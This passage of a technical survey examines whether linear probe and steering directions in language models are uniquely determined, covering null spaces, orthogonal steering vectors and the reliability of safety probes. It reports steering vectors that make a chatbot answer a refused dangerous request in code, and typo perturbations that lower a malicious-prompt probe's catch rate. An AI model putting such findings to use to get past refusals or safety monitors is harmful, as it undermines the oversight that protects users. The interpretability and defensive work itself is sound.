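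*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports exact derivatives for each layer of this model, computed on 1,000 texts. It also gives each layer's condition number, which is the ratio of how much the layer stretches the direction it amplifies most to how much it stretches the one it amplifies least. Typical condition numbers ranged from about a hundred to a million, depending on the layer. Since these ratios are finite, each layer's linear map is invertible and so is the product of all the maps, so no push vanishes completely before the final layer.

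The product's singular values are very uneven, though. Fernando and Guitchounts put its effective rank from the first layer to the last at 6.7, using a definition based on how evenly the squared singular values are spread. Even with such a low effective rank, every direction could still have some effect. If one singular value were 1,000 and the other 4,095 were 1, the effective rank would be 1.06, yet there would be no null vector.

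For most purposes, the added vector v₀ only needs to be nearly null. Suppose a push along v₀ has a thousandth of the effect of an equally long push along the steering vector v. Adding a v₀ that is perpendicular to v and ten times as long turns the steering vector by 84° but changes its effect by about 1%. The equivalent vectors then form a large but limited set, whose size depends on how much change in the output we tolerate and how long a push can be before the linear approximation fails.

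Llama divides the final activation by its root mean square before converting it to logits, so making the activation longer doesn't change the output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant. The activation's own direction is therefore a null direction, but it is different for every prompt.

Because of this normalization, some directions that look inert also affect the model's predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's unembedding maps certain directions to almost zero, and that some neurons write almost exclusively to them. The output of these neurons makes the activation longer, so the normalization shrinks everything else in it and the predictions become less confident. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that removing some directions of this kind changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing random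 ones.

A vector that is null for every prompt has to meet many more conditions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, combine these conditions by averaging JᵀJ over prompts to get a matrix Σ_J. The average squared change in the logits is then vᵀΣ_Jv, which is zero only if v has no effect on any prompt. The number of such vectors depends on how much the directions that affect the output overlap between prompts. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions for a given text. If these were the same 30 for every text, more than 4,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be nearly null for all texts, but if every text had 30 of its own, 137 texts would account for all 4,096.

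Sarkar and Deka estimate that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at one layer of Gemma-2-2B matter for ordinary text, which would leave few null directions. However, they extrapolated this number from counts of influential sparse-autoencoder features, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130. The upper bound is more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer.

Averaging the changes a direction causes across contexts can hide its effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a direction's context coherence as the length of the average change it causes, divided by the average length of the change in each context. Coherence is 1 if the direction causes the same change in every context and 0 if the changes cancel out. A direction with a coherence of 0 causes no change on average, but it may still have a strong effect on every prompt.

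Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the covariance of activations rather than from J. They collected activations for 200 prompts, counted the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01 (57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen), and treated all remaining dimensions as inert. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that the dimensions in which activations vary are the ones the output responds to. The sample size also limits the count. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would count as inert regardless of their effect on the output.

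### Five traits in two models

To test their conclusion, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used existing classifiers to score the steered answers. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

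In the main test, they steered on 100 prompts with v, and then with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But v plus a perpendicular vector still contains all of v, so the test doesn't compare v with an unrelated direction. The longer v is, the less the extra vector turns it. The formula for v doesn't scale it to length one, and if v had length five, the extra vector would turn it by only 11°.

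Another test compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the largest effect size for the difference in their scores was 0.25. Venkatesh and Kurapath find the result for sentiment in Llama, which had the lowest cosine, the most striking because the vectors were more than 120° apart and still gave similar scores (an effect size of 0.19).

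However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and to first order, reversing a vector reverses its effect. Three of the ten cosines were negative, so Venkatesh and Kurapath apparently didn't choose the sign to match v. If the components steered as strongly as v, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way. More likely, neither v nor the components changed the scores much.

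The paper states that v reliably shifts behaviour, but its effect sizes only compare two steered versions of the model with each other, without an unsteered baseline. At a strength of zero, the two steered versions are identical and would also pass the test.

The next-token logits do provide a baseline. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far the logits moved after steering with v, after adding a perpendicular vector as long as v, and after replacing v with a random vector of the same length. The last column is a prediction from the first two distances, explained below.

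| Model and trait | Steering with v | Adding a perpendicular vector | Replacing v with a random vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 | 107 |
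| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 144 | 153 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 128 | 147 |

Adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering itself did. If these vectors were null, the second column of distances would be close to zero. Part of this movement could be a constant added to all logits, which doesn't change the probabilities, but nothing suggests that most of it is.

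Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector always moved the logits less than replacing v with a random one, and they take this to confirm the equivalence. We would expect this for any vectors of this kind, because replacing v means removing its effect as well as adding that of the random vector. If these two changes in the logits are perpendicular, the total distance is the hypotenuse of a right triangle, which is longer than either side. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to v, so we can use the first two distances as the sides. The predictions differ from the measured values by at most 15%.

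The classifier scores can still be similar, because most changes in the logits don't affect how formal or polite an answer is. In that case the two vectors are equivalent for one trait, but not under the formal definition, which requires them to produce the same outputs.

### Would the test have found a difference?

With 100 answers per condition and independent scores, Cohen's d has a standard error of about 0.14. If two conditions did not truly differ, the absolute value of d would still average 0.11, nearly the same as the observed 0.12 and 0.13. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore found no sign of a difference, but a single estimate of 0.12 is also compatible with a true difference of 0.4.

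Showing equivalence is harder than failing to find a difference, because the whole range of plausible differences has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true difference were zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 430 independent answers per condition. Using the same prompts in both conditions could reduce this number.

Some of their results suggest a difference. In a further test with 50 perpendicular vectors per trait, the average effect size was between 0.24 and 0.29 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model, above their threshold. When they compared prompts on different topics and in different genres, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so a noisier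 classifier should make a real difference look smaller, and it doesn't make large values more likely by chance.

Comparing steered models with an unsteered one gives better evidence that different vectors can work equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares mean differences from seven types of training prompt and finds that they point in different directions but steer about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) shows, with 500 test examples for each combination of prompt type and behaviour, that the vectors from every prompt type moved the model's average preference towards the intended answer compared with no steering.

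However, 29% to 43% of the examples moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Two vectors with the same average effect could therefore push many individual examples in opposite directions. Comparing their effects on each example would show whether they are interchangeable.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for writing code

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code when added at layer 8. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. Without steering, the model refused the main test prompt, a dangerous request.

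Jacob G-W then used gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 on one prompt. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, and the effect carried over to other prompts. The search didn't use labelled activations, so these vectors aren't probes and may be poor classifiers.

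The new vectors were also much longer, at around 20 units. The ones tested no longer had any visible effect when scaled down to 7.

One reader suggested that all the vectors contain a small part of a single true coding direction. As with the 20 perpendicular truth probes, the squared cosines with any one direction can't add up to more than 1, so the shared part would have to be very small: for 800 vectors, a typical cosine is at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then move the activation by at most about 0.7 along the shared direction. If the shared part were the only reason the vectors make the model write code, a push of 0.7 along that direction alone would be enough to have the same effect.

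Averaging the vectors tests this idea. The average of 20 vectors has the same component along the shared direction as a typical single vector, while most of the rest cancels out. If only the shared component mattered, the average should work about as well as a single vector, but with the average of the first 20, the model refused. Scaling the average back up to the length of a single vector made the model write code again. At that length, the shared component would have been √20, or about 4.5, times as large as in a single vector. A purely linear effect along one shared direction therefore doesn't explain the results.

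Another reader argued that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular changes into nearly the same activation. On a new prompt, the reader found that the coding vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors didn't. The search had matched these activations on only one prompt, so the similarity on a new one is evidence that the vectors' effects converge, but it doesn't explain why the network has so many such vectors.

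Jacob G-W considered two explanations. The model might represent common concepts such as code in several directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with other concepts. Or the vectors might be adversarial, pushing the activations far outside their usual range and happening to trigger the right behaviour. The vectors are long, which favours the second explanation, but the search didn't penalize length, so shorter ones may exist. To help decide between the two, one could check whether the vectors occur in the activations when the model writes code without steering.

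Either way, this is stronger evidence against uniqueness than the five-trait experiments, because steering clearly changed the behaviour. The result also depends heavily on the rules of the test, since a maximum length of 7 would probably have excluded most of the 800 vectors.

### What a successful intervention rules out

Let g again be the gradient of some behaviour, averaged over the test prompts. For small pushes, measuring the effect of a vector w gives only one number, g·w. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves 4,095 dimensions in which w could differ without changing the result.

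A strong effect is still good evidence that the vector is related to the behaviour, because a cosine of 0.3 with g is far above the chance level. But two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of only 0.09 with each other, an angle of 85°.

Among vectors of a given length, the one along g has the strongest effect, so looking for the strongest effect instead of any effect would give a unique direction. That direction depends on the behaviour, the prompts and the units of the coordinates. It shows what the output is most sensitive to, which need not be how the model represents the concept.

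Fixing the side effect instead of the length, as Sadeghi and Becker did, removes the dependence on units. For a small push a·w, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions is approximately a²wᵀFw/2, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction. If F has an inverse, the most effective direction for a given side effect is

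w = F⁻¹g

This has the same form as the Fisher discriminant, S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and can have the same flat optimum. If some dimensions have little effect on either the behaviour or the other predictions, their weights can change a great deal with almost no effect on the objective.

Testing more behaviours and prompts restricts w further only if their gradients differ. A hundred prompts with nearly the same gradient restrict w hardly more than one prompt does.

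Testing probes for both accuracy and steering rules out more directions than either test does alone. For example, a steering test at a fixed length would rule out the accurate probe (1, 10) from the two-coordinate example if only the first coordinate drives the behaviour. But neither test can distinguish two probes that differ only in dimensions where activations hardly vary and to which the output hardly responds, because the probes give nearly the same scores and have nearly the same effects.

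## Which uses of a probe direction survive, and how can a direction be checked?

Underdetermination affects detection least, because a detector needs good scores, not a particular direction. A probe direction can also be useful for steering, but only an intervention can show whether it is. The claim that a model represents a concept along a particular direction needs the most evidence. That direction, or at least a subspace that contains it, has to reappear when someone trains a new probe on new examples.

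### Detecting a concept

The choice among many near-optimal weight vectors for a detector matters mainly when the detector's inputs differ from the training data, and even a small difference can be enough.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, using the activation at the last token of the user's message. They had ample training data, with about 135,000 examples, or 33 per dimension. In cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.998 and barely varied between folds. They then made about three changes per message that mimic hurried typing, such as replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The AUROC fell only to 0.9925, but at a 1% false alarm rate the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%.

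Training on messages with typos reduced this loss from 12 percentage points to 3.7, so a different weight vector at the same position is much less affected by typos. The loss was only 0.6 points when David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the user's message and trained the probe on activations there. A change of source was harder to handle. Leaving one of their 29 datasets out of training lowered the average AUROC on that dataset to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five types of probe, even without typos.

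Some probes still work after a distribution shift. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model confuses which facts in a prompt belong to which entity. Without retraining, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models when the prompts contained new vocabulary, new distracting text or a new amount of interference. Each test changed only one of these, whereas a new data source usually changes many things at once.

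*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The basic linear probe averages the score w·x over all tokens of the prompt. Another version trains the weights the same way but uses the highest moving average of the score. The table gives error rates in percent.

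| Error | Average over all tokens | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 |
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| False alarms, harmless conversations about security | 8.2 | 75.4 |

The two versions work almost equally well on short prompts. In a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a short harmful request hardly changes the average, but the maximum can easily be high by chance. Comparing the weight vectors wouldn't reveal either problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in very long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the ordinary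 ones. Because of the neural network, it has no single direction in activation space.

They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The test loss is a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed lowered this loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of only 0.003 across probe types. Switching from the linear probe to the best type lowered it by 0.039.

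The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one that was chosen on the validation data. Some gap is inevitable, because the best of 100 test scores is partly due to luck. But the test data also differed from the validation data on purpose. For example, it included very long prompts, and a validation set without them can't be used to find the seed that handles them best.

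Kramár and colleagues also sent prompts with intermediate probe scores to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of prompts whose scores were least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Sending these prompts to a language model should also limit the harm from underdetermination, because among ordinary prompts, near-optimal probes are more likely to disagree about those close to the threshold. But on a prompt unlike the training data, one near-optimal probe may give a very high score and another a very low one. If the deployed probe is the one that is wrong, the prompt won't be sent to the language model, because its score is too extreme.

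Developers may have only a handful of examples of the behaviour they most want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with as few as one positive example. They repeated the training with five or ten seeds that reshuffled the data, so the variation between runs also includes sampling error. With 1 to 10 positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. The gain was only 0.012 when they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. Extra negatives make the estimate of the negative class's average more precise, but they don't reduce the error from having so few positives.

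### Changing behaviour or explaining it

A probe direction can be used for steering even if retraining the probe would give a different direction, as long as the steering effect is reproducible. But a successful test on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee an effect on others.

For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction from activations that had led to right and wrong answers to that question. They rotated the activation at the end of the prompt onto this direction before the model answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, but it stayed at 46% when they used the average of these directions over all questions in a task. Each direction probably contains information about its own question, which averaging removes. A full rotation also replaces what the original activation encoded about the question, so this is a hard test for any shared direction.

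A direction used in an explanation must be reproducible with new examples, and agreement between seeds doesn't show that it is. *MIRAGE* (2026), which trains logistic probes to detect when a model is encoding text, reports cosines of at least 0.998 between directions from three seeds and reasonably concludes that its results aren't an artefact of the seed. But the seed hardly matters for penalized logistic regression if the training set stays the same, so these cosines don't show how similar a direction from a second, independently collected dataset would be.

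A reproducible direction may also track something other than the concept. Patching an activation from early in a chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than patching a late one, so the probes Mehrafarin and Konstas trained might have detected only an activation's position in the chain. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes, which could learn only how often patching from each position leads to a correct answer. These probes had average AUROCs of 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen, against 0.84 and 0.80 for the original probes, so position explains little of the result. A direction that passes such tests may still play no part in the model's behaviour, so explaining that behaviour also requires interventions.

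### How to check a direction

Start by dividing the examples at random into two halves and training a probe on each. Activations from the same conversation or chain of reasoning resemble one another, so they have to stay in the same half. The two probes then share no examples, and their cosine needs no correction for overlap. It does understate how well probes trained on the full number of examples would agree. If the variance of the errors is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a cosine of r between the halves corresponds to

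2r / (1 + r)

between two independent samples of full size. A cosine of 0.5 would become 0.67. Repeat this for several random divisions and report the range of cosines next to the range of AUROCs, because nearly constant AUROCs can hide very different directions.

The next step is to vary the penalty over several orders of magnitude. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and chose among them without using the probe's evaluation examples. That is the right way to pick a detector, but to check a direction, it is better to keep every penalty whose AUROC is within one standard error of the best, since there is little evidence that any of them is better than the others, and to report the smallest cosine between any two of the resulting directions.

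Interpreting the cosine between two different probes requires knowing the chance level and how well each probe agrees with its own refits. The usual chance level, 1/√d, is too low if the directions lie mostly in the few dimensions in which the activations vary. Training the same kind of probe on shuffled labels gives a chance level that accounts for this.

Refits show how much of the difference between two probes is sampling error. Suppose a probe for lying and a probe for flattery have a cosine of c, and independent refits of each have cosines of r₁ and r₂. With unlimited data, the cosine between the two probes would be about

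c / √(r₁r₂)

If c is 0.3 and refits agree at 0.9, the formula gives 0.33, so the two directions are different. If refits agree at only 0.4, it gives 0.75, and most of the apparent difference is noise. The formula requires independent errors, so the two probes must not share examples, including the ordinary prompts that researchers often reuse as negatives. When r₁ or r₂ is close to the chance level, the result is meaningless.

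For a detector, the next step is to compare scores on data unlike the training set, such as longer documents or text from another source. Correlating the scores of two existing probes takes no labels, unlike the comparison with a reference probe that Ying and colleagues used. This correlation is the two probes' Mahalanobis cosine on the new data, and a low value is a warning. If it equals r, then at least one of the two probes has scores that correlate with the true labels no more than

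√((1 + r)/2)

times as strongly as those of the best linear probe for that data. This follows from the geometry of angles: if two directions are an angle θ apart, no third direction can be closer than θ/2 to both. With r = 0.3, at least one probe reaches no more than 81% of the best possible correlation.

A high correlation is less informative because both probes may rely on the same misleading feature, so some of the new data needs labels. Researchers should fix the threshold beforehand and report missed cases and false alarms at that threshold. AUROC alone is not enough, since the typos in David and colleagues' experiment hardly affected it. Estimating a false alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points requires about 2,500 benign examples.

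All these measurements should include the mean difference. It has no settings to tune, so it shows how much the data alone determine, and it is a strong baseline for steering. If a trained probe is no more accurate than the mean difference on shifted data, there is little reason to prefer the probe's less stable direction. If the probe is more accurate but has a low cosine with the mean difference, one should not describe its direction as the way activations shift when the concept is present.

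To compare how directions steer, one first has to equalize their side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did on neutral text. They warn that the directions may still disrupt the task itself differently, so refusals and broken answers on the task prompts are also worth counting.

Random directions with the same side effect serve as a control, but one of them is not enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model along a probe direction to make one category of outcome, "social", more or less frequent. At one strength, a single random direction lowered the category's frequency by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Steering towards the category had a larger effect than steering away from it when measured against this random control (+23.7 points and −17.8), but a smaller effect when measured against no steering (about +17.1 and −24.4). With 19 random directions, a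 probe direction no better than random would have a larger effect than all of them only one time in 20.

### What averaging several probes can fix

If several probes disagree, averaging their directions makes the result more reproducible. Suppose m probes, each trained on a separate sample, have a cosine of r with one another. Two such averages then have a cosine of

mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For the reasoning probes in Llama, the earlier estimate of r was 0.28, so averaging ten probes would raise the cosine to 0.80. But ten separate samples contain ten times as much data as one. If the variance of the errors is inversely proportional to the sample size, a single probe trained on all the data would reach the same cosine.

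Averaging probes trained on the same examples removes only variation that doesn't come from the examples, such as variation from random starting weights. Starting a linear probe's weights at zero can avoid the variation from starting weights in a single run. Averaging probes that were each refit without some of the examples doesn't remove the full dataset's sampling error, because they all share it.

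Averaging the scores of linear probes is the same as averaging their weights and offsets, so the combined detector takes no more compute to run than one probe. Averaging the scores of nonlinear probes, such as the one Kramár and colleagues selected, generally requires running every probe.

Averaging probes from different datasets can help remove a correlate, but not one that all the probes share. In the earlier example with truth and sentence length, the probes (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which has no length component. This works only if somebody chooses datasets whose correlates cancel, which requires knowing what those correlates might be.

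An average may also be worse than the best probe in it. D'Amour reports that this happened on some stress tests where equally accurate models differed widely. If only one probe in ten ignores a misleading feature, averaging it with the others produces a probe that uses the feature. A stress test can identify the one probe that ignores it.

### Reporting a subspace instead of a direction

The space that a set of directions spans may be reproducible even when the individual directions aren't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this for sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of feature directions without labels. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if any feature in that autoencoder had a cosine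 similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while a tenth recurred in 5% or fewer.

Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the dimensions that best capture the unstable features of one autoencoder also capture those of the other autoencoders well. A synthetic experiment suggests why. In a space of 32 dimensions, they created 80 features with generic directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different starting weights found the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of vectors can describe the points in a plane about equally well, and the starting weights affect which set an autoencoder learns.

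The shared subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane, since the effective rank of the unstable features was about 60% of the number of dimensions. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any vector, so some overlap between autoencoders is guaranteed. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

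Their explanation doesn't carry over directly to supervised probes, which they didn't test. An autoencoder can learn any of several sets of directions for the same subspace. Retrained probes differ mainly because of sampling errors, which point in new directions each time.

A short calculation shows what this means for a subspace. Suppose ten probes from separate samples have a common component, their errors are perpendicular to one another, and any two have a cosine of r. The ten-dimensional space they span contains a share of

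10r² / (1 + 9r)

of the squared length of a new probe. For r = 0.28, this is 22%. The average of the ten probes, a single direction, contains exactly the same share. The other nine dimensions consist of errors that a new sample won't reproduce. It therefore makes sense to report a subspace only if it contains clearly more of a new probe than the average does.

A subspace could pass this test if the dataset determines how a probe mixes several features. The truth probes (2, 1) and (2, −1) are 53° apart, but both lie in the plane of truth and length, as would a probe from a third dataset with a different relation between the two. So the plane is reproducible even though the direction isn't, but it shouldn't be called the truth subspace, because one of its two dimensions is length. A subspace could also pass the test for a concept with many classes, such as part of speech, where the differences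 between the class means span a subspace and no single direction can represent them all.

Overlap between subspaces also needs a control. Probes trained with a squared penalty are weighted sums of their training activations, so the subspaces of refits that share examples overlap substantially whatever the labels are. Training probes on the same activations with shuffled labels shows how much overlap to expect from the shared examples alone. Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar control when they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, although many still received convincing automatic explanations.
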